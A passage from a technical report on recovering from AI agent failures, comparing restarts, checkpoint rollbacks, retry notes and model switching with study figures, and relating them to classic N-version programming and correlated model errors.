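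The researchers then ran real restarts, in which the agent made eight new attempts with the remaining budget for each of the 30 runs with a measured restart point. It succeeded in 39% of these 240 attempts. The predicted success rate for restarting was 45%, and the estimated rate for continuing was 26%.

In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same. The predicted gain in those cases was due to chance, because the eight original runs had gone unusually well. The new attempts did worse than predicted in nine of the 13 and better in none. On one Django task that the agent had originally solved twice in eight runs, all 24 new attempts failed. The real gain must therefore have come from the other 17 runs. The researchers did not remeasure the chance of success from continuing, so the 26% may be too low for a similar reason.

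A weaker agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results on 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations. Its losses were gradual in 40 runs and sudden in 20, and $V$ did not drop at 63% of the steps that judges named. Restarting at the measured point gained only 5 percentage points, because this agent is slow and seldom succeeds with a reduced budget. Restarting at a judge's step lost 3 to 13 points. More than half of the agent's continuations ran out of steps, well above the limit the researchers had set for a reliable measurement, so they treat its restart results as secondary.

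### Predicting failure from the first 20,000 tokens

An agent in everyday use has no measured $V$, so it would need some sign in the run itself that the attempt is going badly. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for such signs in the 147,002 coding runs described in the previous section. They mostly used the first 20,000 tokens of each run, when nearly all runs were still going. In the largest collection, agents had already run tests in 88% of runs and edited code in a third by that point.

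A predictor can appear to work merely by recognising hard tasks. To rule this out, the researchers compared successful and failed runs of the same task. A useful predictor should give the successful run the higher score well over half the time. A model based on counts of the agent's actions did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The result was the same for a version trained only on differences between runs of the same task, and for a small language model that read the recent messages. After 60,000 tokens the count-based model reached 56%, but by then more than three quarters of the runs had finished.

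The researchers then replayed the records to see what restarting would have achieved. If a run's score at 20,000 tokens was below a threshold, they replaced it with another recorded run of the same task, chosen at random. The two runs shared a cap of 30,000, 50,000, 75,000 or 100,000 tokens. For comparison, they also restarted the same number of runs at random. They tested 224 configurations, covering four combinations of model and harness, four caps, seven thresholds and the two ways of choosing which runs to restart. In 216 of them, letting every run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens. Seven were ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the share of tasks solved by 0.003 percentage points but used slightly more tokens.

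Restarting had little chance in half of these configurations. With a cap of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, the new run had at most 30,000 left, and at least 91% of runs need more than that. But continuing also did better in 111 of the 112 configurations with the larger caps. With Qwen3.5 on SWE-agent and a cap of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting the lower-scoring half of runs solved 20.7% and used 69,900.

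The definitions of $V$ and $R$ explain why. If few runs have finished by step $t$, the average $V$ of the remaining ones is close to $R(B)$, the chance that a run succeeds with the full budget. A restarted run succeeds with probability $R(B-t)$, which can't be higher than $R(B)$. So without information that separates bad runs from good ones, restarting loses the steps already used without improving the chance of success. When the researchers removed the cap, it made almost no difference which runs they restarted.

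Using the scores beat random restarts by up to 2 percentage points under the 75,000-token cap. Srinivasan and colleagues traced nearly all of this gain to differences between tasks. The predictor mostly stopped runs on hard tasks, which would probably have failed anyway, so it threw away fewer successes than random restarts did.

These results are compatible with the 13-point gain that Shen and colleagues found. Restarting every run at step 10 lowers success in their table too, from 0.44 to 0.37. Their gain depends on knowing $V$, which took hundreds of continuations per run, and on not restarting successful runs. Their restarts also came after an average of 7 steps out of 100, whereas the replayed restarts came after at least a fifth of the token budget.

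It is harder to explain why the predictors found no early differences in prospects between runs of the same task. According to the $V$ curves, many failing runs have lost most of their chance of success by the time the agent makes its first edit, so such differences should exist. Counting actions can't reveal a wrong diagnosis, and the small language model read at most 4,096 tokens. A stronger model might do better, but the GPT-6 judges read complete runs and still found mistakes in most of the successful ones.

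### Keeping the edits

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to discard the agent's conclusions but keep its code edits. A small language model reads the task and the last eight steps and raises an alarm if the run seems likely to fail. After an alarm, the agent continues until it has gone five steps without an edit, so that the system doesn't save a half-finished change. A new run then begins with a full budget and no record of the old conversation. The old edits are not applied at first, and the prompt describes them as an unverified lead. The new agent can inspect them, apply them or remove them again.

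In tests on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task, the agent succeeded in 66.6% of runs without intervention. With the alarm set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, a fresh restart raised this to 66.8%, and a restart with the old edits raised it to 71.8%. The published rates correspond to the following numbers of runs.

| After an alarm | Would have failed, now succeed | Would have succeeded, now fail | Net gain in 500 runs |
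|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh restart | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 1 |
| Restart with old edits | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 26 |

Keeping the old edits rescued ten more failing runs than a fresh restart did, and it also prevented 15 losses among the runs that should never have been stopped. Most of the benefit therefore comes from limiting the damage of false alarms. Waiting for the edits to settle before saving them helps limit that damage. The system lost 9% of the wrongly stopped runs when it waited and 19% when it saved the edits immediately.

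Fresh restarts succeeded on 20% of failing runs, close to the 17% implied by Shen and colleagues' repeated runs with the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. This suggests that the alarm mostly catches ordinary failures, which have the usual low chance of success on a retry.

Two other models gained 3 to 4 percentage points with the old edits and 1.4 to 2.6 with a fresh restart. With the old edits, however, the system used 44% more tokens than a single run for the main model, compared with 18% more for fresh restarts. If a verifier could recognise failures at the end of a run, retrying each one from scratch at a 17% success rate would add about 6 points without losing any successes.

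Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a rule for when such interruptions are worthwhile. Let $f$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

$$f r - (1-f)d,$$

which is positive when $f > d/(r+d)$. In the table above, a fresh restart has an $r$ of 13.8% and a $d$ of 6.6%, so it helps only if more than 32% of runs fail. The actual figure was 33.4%, which is why the gain was so small. With the old edits, the threshold falls to 10%.

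Vasudev and colleagues tested the shortest possible rollback. Whenever a trained critic predicted failure, their system undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The critic was very good at predicting which runs would fail, but the results were mostly neutral or bad. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70%. On simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8% to 7.9%. Accurate prediction isn't enough if the agent handles the interruption badly or if the cause of the failure lies more than one step back.

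### Choosing a checkpoint in between

When it's unclear which step caused a failure, the agent can go back far enough to cover most of the possibilities. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds an unbroken stretch of steps likely to contain the decisive error. The method uses a model to score each step, and a set of failed runs with known errors to work out how long the stretch must be to contain the error in, say, 80% of cases. The system then rolls back to the first step of the stretch. The guarantee holds if new failures resemble the ones in that set.

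The method was tested on school mathematics problems, with one agent in a multi-agent system told to make a mistake at a random step. After the rollback, the system saw the failed attempt and tried again. It succeeded in 77% of cases when the errors were mostly early, 68% when they were mostly in the middle and 75% when they were mostly late. Rolling back to the single most suspicious step gave 76%, 67% and 71%, and the differences between the two approaches are within the margin of error. Going back far enough to include the error more often didn't reliably improve the results. For errors in the middle, a different way of choosing the steps went back far enough in 95% of cases, but only 59% of the retries succeeded.

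Planted errors also make the test easier, since the instruction that caused them is presumably gone on the retry. On 184 real failures with human-labelled errors, the version used for the rollbacks could rule out only the first 12% of steps, on average, as the location of the error. Rolling back to the end of those steps is nearly the same as restarting.

Agents that operate a desktop computer seem to gain more from returning to an intermediate checkpoint than from a full restart. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took 83 failed runs of the model EvoCUA-32B on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They let the agent retry up to five times from each of four points: the start, the step before the error, a random earlier step, and a step chosen by a language model. All three later points led to more successes than the start, but the advantage shrank as the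 number of retries grew.

Returning to even a random earlier step worked better than restarting, so finding the exact error can't fully explain the advantage. Going back partway probably helps because a desktop agent has often completed useful work before it fails, such as opening the right document and finding the right menu. In Shen and colleagues' coding tasks, by contrast, the early steps are mostly reading, and many runs go wrong there.

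For these tests, Bang and colleagues rebuilt each earlier state by resetting the machine and replaying the recorded actions. Many real desktops and websites can't be reset, so the agent would have to undo its mistakes by clicking and typing, which agents rarely do unprompted. After a deliberate one-step mistake, EvoCUA-32B restored the previous state less than 1% of the time. When the researchers explicitly told agents to return to a given state, the success rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points across the models tested.

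An imperfect rollback can leave the agent worse off than no rollback. On complete tasks with explicit recovery added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B solved slightly more, but EvoCUA-32B's success rate fell from 54.9% to 51.6% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's from 17.3% to 15.7%. The differences are small, and each average covers only two runs. In one run where rollback went wrong, the agent was supposed to return to an open font menu but ended up with a terminal window covering it. It then scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still in view.

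## Should the retry be told about the failed attempt?

A short, accurate note on why an attempt failed usually makes the next one more likely to succeed. Showing the agent the full record can lead it to repeat the failed attempt, and a note that gets the cause wrong doesn't seem to help.

After a rollback, the harness can show the agent everything it did before, a summary, or nothing. Showing nothing removes the wrong conclusions that the agent would otherwise reread, but also the evidence that could stop it from repeating the mistake.

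In the supplies task, every 200 first failures consist of 80 garbled tool calls and 120 misreadings. A blind retry fixes 79 of the garbled calls but none of the misreadings. A note that the quantities are in boxes could fix the misreadings, but it can do little for the garbled calls and may distract the agent. If notes corrected 12 of the 120 misreadings, they would be worth including as long as they spoiled fewer than 12 of the 79 retries that would succeed without them. If they corrected half of the misreadings and spoiled no retries, 74% of orders would succeed with one retry per step, up from 54.5%.

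### Repeating a call that just failed

Most harnesses leave a failed tool call and its error message in the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this assumption on six small open models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Each test stopped at a point where an agent had to choose its next call. Gumaan created an incorrect call by slightly altering the right one, for instance by dropping a required argument, and measured how likely the model was to write the incorrect call before and after its failure was added to the context.

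If $C$ is the context, $a$ the wrong call and $o$ the error message, the benefit of the record is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o),$$

which is positive if seeing the failure makes the model less likely to write the call again. It was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

At temperature 0, the models would have written the failed call again word for word in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases. A Qwen2.5 model repeated it in 3%, and the other two models never did.

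To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded." Most of the effect remained, so it comes mainly from having the call's text in the context, where a small model tends to copy it. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Replacing the call and its error message with only a description of the error removed most of the effect. A bare "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well as the description.

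In a second experiment, the smallest Qwen2.5 model carried out 24 simulated office tasks at temperature 0, with up to six steps per task.

| What the agent sees after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
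| A description of the error, without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Nothing | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| The call and the error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| A description of the error, with exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |

The agent repeated itself by far the most when it was shown nothing about the failed attempt. This is a blind retry at temperature 0, so the model reads the same context and writes the same call. A run with one good call followed by five identical bad ones has a repeat rate of 80%, so the agent almost never tried a different call once it had failed. With ordinary random sampling, it would sometimes have written something else, so the result is an argument against deterministic retries, not against clearing the context in general.

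The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition. Repetition fell from 31% to 24%, which is well within the margin of error, and in the first experiment the instruction barely changed the probability of the failed call. The agent solved 14 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it, but Gumaan leaves the reason open.

To block repeats, the harness rules out the last token whenever the model is about to complete a call that has already failed. This cut the repeat rate from 31% to 8% but solved no additional tasks. In one run, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file and wrote the number as a Python expression that the tool could not read. It sent the same call five times. With repeats blocked, it kept the faulty expression and added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument.

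These findings may not apply to the much larger models that most agents use. Within each model family, the larger model was less inclined to repeat the failed call. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan argues against using the line as a prediction.

### A model of contaminated retries

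Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, puts the case for clearing the context in mathematical form. A task consists of $T$ tool calls, each of which fails with probability $\epsilon_0$, so the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\epsilon_0)^T$. If it fails, its record stays in the context and raises the failure rate per call to $\epsilon_1$. Every later attempt then succeeds with a lower probability, $p_1 = (1-\epsilon_1)^T$. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

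$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

This formula follows from the assumptions. To support them, Yang uses published results for the coding agent Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 76.1% of tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Setting $p_1$ to 11.3% makes the formula give 81.2%.

The match is no evidence for the model, because Yang fitted the model's one free parameter to a single number. Some $p_1$ below $p_0$ would have matched any result from 76.1% up to 98.6% equally well. Yang also concludes that contamination makes each call 7.1 times as likely to fail, but that figure depends on assuming eight calls per task. With one call per task, it would be 3.7.

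Uneven task difficulty explains the same numbers without any contamination. Yang's comparison data come from two coding agents that started each attempt afresh. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, five independent attempts would solve 86.7%, but it solved 49.5%. OpenHands solved 44.1%, compared with a predicted 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to uneven difficulty and treats them as a separate problem. Yet the contamination formula fits them just as well, with a $p_1$ of 6.8% for USEagent and 6.5% for OpenHands, even though neither agent had an earlier attempt in its context.

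Verdent's results can also be explained without contamination. Under the Beta model from earlier in the report, clean attempts with an intraclass correlation of 0.81 would solve 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. That correlation is within the range of 0.71 to 0.82 that Srinivasan and colleagues measured in their coding runs. It isn't clear that Verdent's attempts shared a context. Yang infers that they did from the phrase "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which could also describe three fresh restarts.

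The distinction affects how much an operator should expect from clearing the context. Yang calculates that clearing it would let Verdent solve 21% more tasks with three attempts, assuming that a retry with a cleared context succeeds 76.1% of the time after a failure. In the coding data from earlier sections, fresh restarts after a failure succeeded about 10% to 17% of the time, close to the 11.3% that Yang attributes to contamination.

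Some of the theorems built on the formula are also wrong. Yang defines $a = \log\frac{1}{1-p_0}$ and $b = \log\frac{1}{1-p_1}$ and states that $b > a$, but $b$ must be smaller than $a$ because $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$. One theorem then gives $1 - a/b$ as a positive lower bound on the number of extra attempts that contamination causes. With Verdent's figures, that bound is about −11, so it doesn't show that contamination causes any extra attempts.

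Another theorem gives the best number of calls per attempt, $T$, for a total budget of $B$ calls. Its proof uses $(1-\epsilon_0)^T(1-\epsilon_1)^{B/T}$ as the probability that every attempt fails, but the first factor is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. The correct expression, $(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{B/T-1}$, always gets smaller as attempts get shorter, because short attempts succeed more often and the budget allows more of them. With 100 calls that each fail 12% of the time, the theorem's optimum is ten attempts of ten calls, which succeed at least once 96% of the time. Twenty attempts of five calls would be almost certain to produce at least one success. The basic success formula is the only one that is safe to use, provided $p_1$ is measured on retries.

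### Rolling back with a note

Zhuang and colleagues make the strongest case for letting the agent remember the failed attempt. They tested their rollback system on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, a program checked the requirements in order and described the first unmet one. A run ended when the agent succeeded or failed the same requirement on five submissions in a row. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

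| What happens after a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent continues, and a second model vets every action for safety | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent restarts from the beginning with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent can return to a checkpoint it chooses, with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% |

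The four strategies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the note, so the researchers also removed one part of the rollback system at a time for GPT-5.4. The success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2% without the note, and to 65.9% when they restored the files but left the whole conversation in the context. A short note thus worked better than either no information or the full record.

The size of both effects is doubtful. The experiments used a temperature of 0, so a rollback without a note returned the agent to a context it had already seen, where it would tend to make the same decision again. This probably explains why rolling back without a note did worse than not rolling back at all. With random sampling, the variant without notes might have done considerably better. In the variant with the full conversation, the agent saw descriptions of file changes that the rollback had undone.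 That mismatch, rather than the agent's earlier reasoning, may have hurt its performance.

The image catalogue task from the first section shows how a good note can help a retry. The agent that could roll back initially made the same mistake as the one that carried on. It then returned to the checkpoint just before it ran the generator, with a note that the wrong setting had destroyed the original files, and it chose the right setting and met all ten requirements. The agent that restarted from the beginning with notes got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs. It made 26 new attempts without meeting every requirement, and the last one got through only the first eight.

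Losing finished work can outweigh the benefit of the notes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent solved 63 when it restarted with notes, 70 when it carried on, and 74 when it could return to a checkpoint.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and continued each one twice from the same failed state. Both copies of the agent received the same record of the failure and a request to try a different approach, but only one could roll back. The copy that could roll back recovered in 15 cases, and the other in 4. Because both started with the same information, the difference mainly reflects the ability to roll back. Telling an agent that it is stuck seems to help little while the failed work and the old conversation remain.

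*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* tests the effect of the note more cleanly. In its system, a model reviews the agent's progress, decides when to roll back and how far, and writes a note for the next attempt. In the "rollback only" version, the model worked as usual but the agent never saw the note. The table shows success rates on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments that the agent carries out through text commands.

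| Model | No recovery | Note only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

Adding the note to a rollback gained 7.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 5.5 for Qwen3.8-27B, but only 1.3 for Qwen3-14B, or three to four of the 271 tasks. Each model wrote its own notes, so Qwen3-14B, the weakest model, may have written poor notes or been unable to use good ones.

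The instructions for writing these notes are meant to keep them from misleading the next attempt. A cause of failure must include the conditions in which it applied, because a bare "X does not work" would stop the next attempt from using X anywhere. The note must not claim that the task is impossible or that something does not exist, since a failed search covers only the places the agent looked. It must also not describe the present. For example, an agent that found a key before the rollback still knows where the key was but is no longer carrying it.

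The study also tested Reflexion, a 2023 method in which the agent writes a reflection on a failed attempt and then restarts the whole task. On ScienceWorld, Reflexion raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 31.4% to 35.4% but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 67.9% to 62.4%. The two attempts shared one budget of steps, so the restart rather than the reflection may have caused DeepSeek-V3's drop.

### Notes that miss the cause

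Notes made almost no difference in *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents play puzzle games by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place and the player can move a screw only into a free hole. Some moves release a board and open up space, while others just fill a hole. Once no free holes are left, the player can't win the level, but the game doesn't signal this, and further moves have no effect.

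For each of 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers restarted the level three times and gave the model up to five minutes per retry. The model tried once with its history cleared, once with its history kept, and once with a structured account it had written of its actions, the suspected cause of failure and a plan for the next attempt. None of the 72 retries finished the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before.

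They then repeated the experiment on six failures with three GPT-5.6 models. Again, none of the 54 retries finished.

| What the model has from the failed attempt | Retries that hit the same dead end | Average best progress (1 = level finished) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 18 | 0.124 |
| Its full history | 16 of 18 | 0.089 |
| A structured account | 15 of 18 | 0.130 |

The structured account improved progress by only 0.006 over a cleared history. Retries with the full history did slightly worse, which is consistent with contamination, but 18 retries per condition are too few to show it.

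The levels may also have been too hard for a single retry to show any benefit. In a longer session where it could write code, GPT-6 Astra hit a dead end on each of its first five attempts at another Bolt Unscrew level without removing any boards. It solved the level on its eighth attempt.

The accounts may not have helped because the model misdiagnosed the failure. Zhang and colleagues read the 24 accounts from the first experiment and found that in every one, the model blamed something like a click that had not registered or a missing screenshot. It never mentioned that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in fifteen accounts it told the next attempt to resume the plan that had just failed. Some of the histories ended before the final dead end appeared on screen, so the model did not always have the full evidence.

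Accurate information from outside had a large but limited effect. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 boards that were already lost. Without help, the model got back to a playable board in 8 cases. When they added to the prompt that the puzzle could no longer be completed by normal play, it recovered in 23. It still didn't finish any of these levels, and most of the runs that recovered ended in a new dead end. The model was told that it had failed but not why. In a separate test on all the games, even a complete explanation of the rules raised the share of levels completed only from 50% to 60%.

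### What to put in the note

The evidence favours removing the old conversation and adding a short note on why the attempt failed, if the cause is already known. Zhuang and colleagues' agents had a program that described the unmet requirement, whereas the puzzle agents had to figure out for themselves why their moves had stopped working. GPT-5.6 Sol is a newer model than GPT-5.4, so a better model does not make up for a missing diagnosis.

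In the supplies task, telling the agent that "the department asked for 12 boxes and the form lists 12 single pens" would probably lead it to fix the order. If the verifier reports only that the step failed, the agent may decide that the form didn't save properly and enter the same quantity again. In that case, it is better for the harness to record what the agent tried and what happened than to ask the agent to guess the cause.

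The note should leave out the text of the failed call for very small models. No comparable measurement exists for larger models, and quoting the call there may help the agent identify the error. Models about as strong as Qwen3-14B gain little from notes they write themselves.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the information in a note. Any note changes the context, and at temperature 0 that alone can break a loop. In Gumaan's office tasks, the repeat rate was 80% when the agent was shown nothing and 16% when it was shown a brief description of the error, but it solved eight tasks either way. Neither rollback study tested a note without useful content. A proper comparison would return an agent to the same checkpoints at a normal temperature and give it nothing, a note without useful content, an accurate note or the full record.

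## Do different prompts, settings or models make retries less alike?

Changing the prompt, settings or model before a retry in effect brings in a second agent. The value of the change depends on how often the second agent succeeds on tasks where the first one fails. That depends on how good the second agent is and on how far the same tasks are hard for both. A change that makes attempts less alike may still not be worth making, because it can also make each attempt less likely to succeed.

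### When switching beats retrying

Suppose agent A has just failed at a checkpoint, and the harness can hand the retry to agent B. B may be another model, or the same model with a different prompt. At this checkpoint the two succeed with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their average success rates over all checkpoints are $s_A$ and $s_B$. The chance that A fails and B then succeeds is $(1-p_A)p_B$, which averages to

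$$E[(1-p_A)\,p_B] = s_B(1-s_A) - \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

Dividing by $1-s_A$, the chance that A fails, gives

$$P(\text{B succeeds} \mid \text{A failed}) = s_B - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{1-s_A}.$$

The covariance is positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents. If B is the same as A, the covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(p_A)$, and the formula becomes $s(1-\rho)$ again.

Let A succeed in 70% of first attempts and B in only 50%, each with an intraclass correlation of 0.8, which is typical of coding agents. Retrying A then works $0.7 \times 0.2 = 14\%$ of the time. The standard deviation of $p_A$ is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} = 0.410$, and that of $p_B$ is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.447$. If $r$ is the correlation between the two agents' success rates over tasks, B succeeds after A's failures with probability

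$$0.5 - \frac{0.410 \times 0.447}{0.3}\,r = 0.5 - 0.611\,r.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Chance that B succeeds after A fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 0.59 | 14% (same as retrying A) |
| 0.75 | 4% |

The weaker agent is therefore the better choice only if $r$ is below about 0.59. For these two agents $r$ can't be higher than 0.82, because at that value B never solves anything that A failed.

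Switching to a stronger agent is safer. If A solves 70 tasks out of 100 and B solves 80, B must solve at least ten of the 30 tasks that A failed, or a third of them. In general, B solves at least a fraction $(s_B-s_A)/(1-s_A)$ of the tasks that A fails. If the two agents have the same success rate and the same $\rho$, switching can't do worse than retrying, since $r$ is at most 1.

In the supplies task, one blind retry per step gets 54.5% of orders right, because the model misreads the same lines again. If another model with the same error rates handled the retries, and half of the lines it misread were ones the first model also misread, 73% of orders would succeed. If the two models' misreadings were unrelated, 98% would succeed.

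### Programs written separately

Engineers have also tried varying ordinary programs, where an exact repeat reproduces most bugs. A recovery block, a design from 1975, checks a program's result. If the check fails, it restores the earlier state and runs a different program that does the same job. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made them cheap to produce.

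Both designs work best if separately written programs seldom fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

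The programs had an average failure rate of only 0.07%, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Shared faults turned up across both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them.

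These counts also show how often switching programs would help. When the input from a recorded failure is given to another of the 27 programs, picked at random, that program also fails 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if failures were independent. The failures are strongly related, but the replacement still gets the right answer 98% of the time. One bad program accounts for half of all the failures, which may inflate the 98% figure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment with commercial programmers in which a recovery block with two versions masked about 70% of the first version's failures.

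Knight and Leveson's result angered supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were a small classroom exercise, written without a rigorous method and tested too little. In their own later experiment, six teams wrote a control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

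In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their critics had not published failure rates or a test of independence for the six-language programs. A NASA study of 20 programs, written using a method similar to the critics', had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

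Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the question their experiment was designed to answer. Nobody had tested the critics' other claim, that a stricter method would make joint failures rarer. Knight and Leveson had never said that N-version programming was useless, and their data suggest that it can help. On average, a majority vote among three of their programs failed on 0.004% of inputs, far less often than a single program.

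### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this is

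$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts by one agent, with each attempt corresponding to a programmer.

When failures are rare, even a small variance matters. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent. But the example assumes that no programs fail on nearly 99% of inputs and that one in ten fails on the hardest inputs, so 17 are needed.

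Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, such as in different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$, and both programs fail with probability

$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

This is the two-agent formula written in terms of failures. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative, and A and B fail together less often than independent programs would. This is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real project.

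A theorem by Littlewood and Miller shows that when one success is enough and several methods are equally good, spreading the attempts over them as evenly as possible works best. With three equally good models and five attempts, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The theorem doesn't cover majority votes, which mixing methods can make less reliable, or methods of unequal quality. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even if method B fails on quite different inputs from method A, B may be so unreliable that two programs built with A make a better pair than one from each.

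### Changing the input instead

Writing a second program is expensive. *Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988) proposed keeping the same program and changing its input to a different but equivalent form. Its "retry block" runs the program and checks the result. If the check fails, it re-expresses the input and runs the program again. The idea was that many bugs affect only a small region of possible inputs, so a slightly different input may avoid the bug.

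They tried this on seven faults from Knight and Leveson's programs. Radar measurements are imprecise anyway, so before each retry they moved every radar point 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 in a random direction, on coordinates that ran from −40 to 40. The results appear in an early version of the paper, included in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). The table gives the share of the original failures that remained.

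| Fault | One retry, moved 0.001 | One retry, moved 0.1 | Three retries, moved 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven faults | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fault 7.1 | 92% | 26% | 3% |
| Fault 9.1 | 99% | 39% | 7% |
| Fault 6.2 | 100% | 87% | 75% |

An exact retry would have left 100% of the failures in every row, because these programs give the same output for the same input. The smallest change to the input was enough for four faults, but most retries on fault 6.2 failed even with the largest change. The outcomes of repeated retries were also still related. If every retry on fault 6.2 had the same 87% chance of failing, three retries would leave 66% of the failures, but they left 75%. Some inputs lie so deep inside the faulty region that small changes seldom move them out of it.

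For an agent, the equivalent is to reword the task without changing its meaning. Ammann and Knight moved the points by a mechanical rule, but rewording an instruction requires understanding it. If the model that misread "quantities in boxes" writes the new version, it may well write "order 12 pens", and the retry will then start from a wrong instruction instead of a misleading one. It would be better to have a person or a different model reword the task.

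### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions (Helm) and one with 349 models and 12,032 questions (Hugging Face). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same option on questions both got wrong. They excluded the rest because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

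Every Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they picked at random among those options. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and random picks would agree 12.7% of the time, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It also rose with accuracy, even between models with nothing obvious in common. Switching from one leading model to another company's may therefore help less than their different origins suggest.

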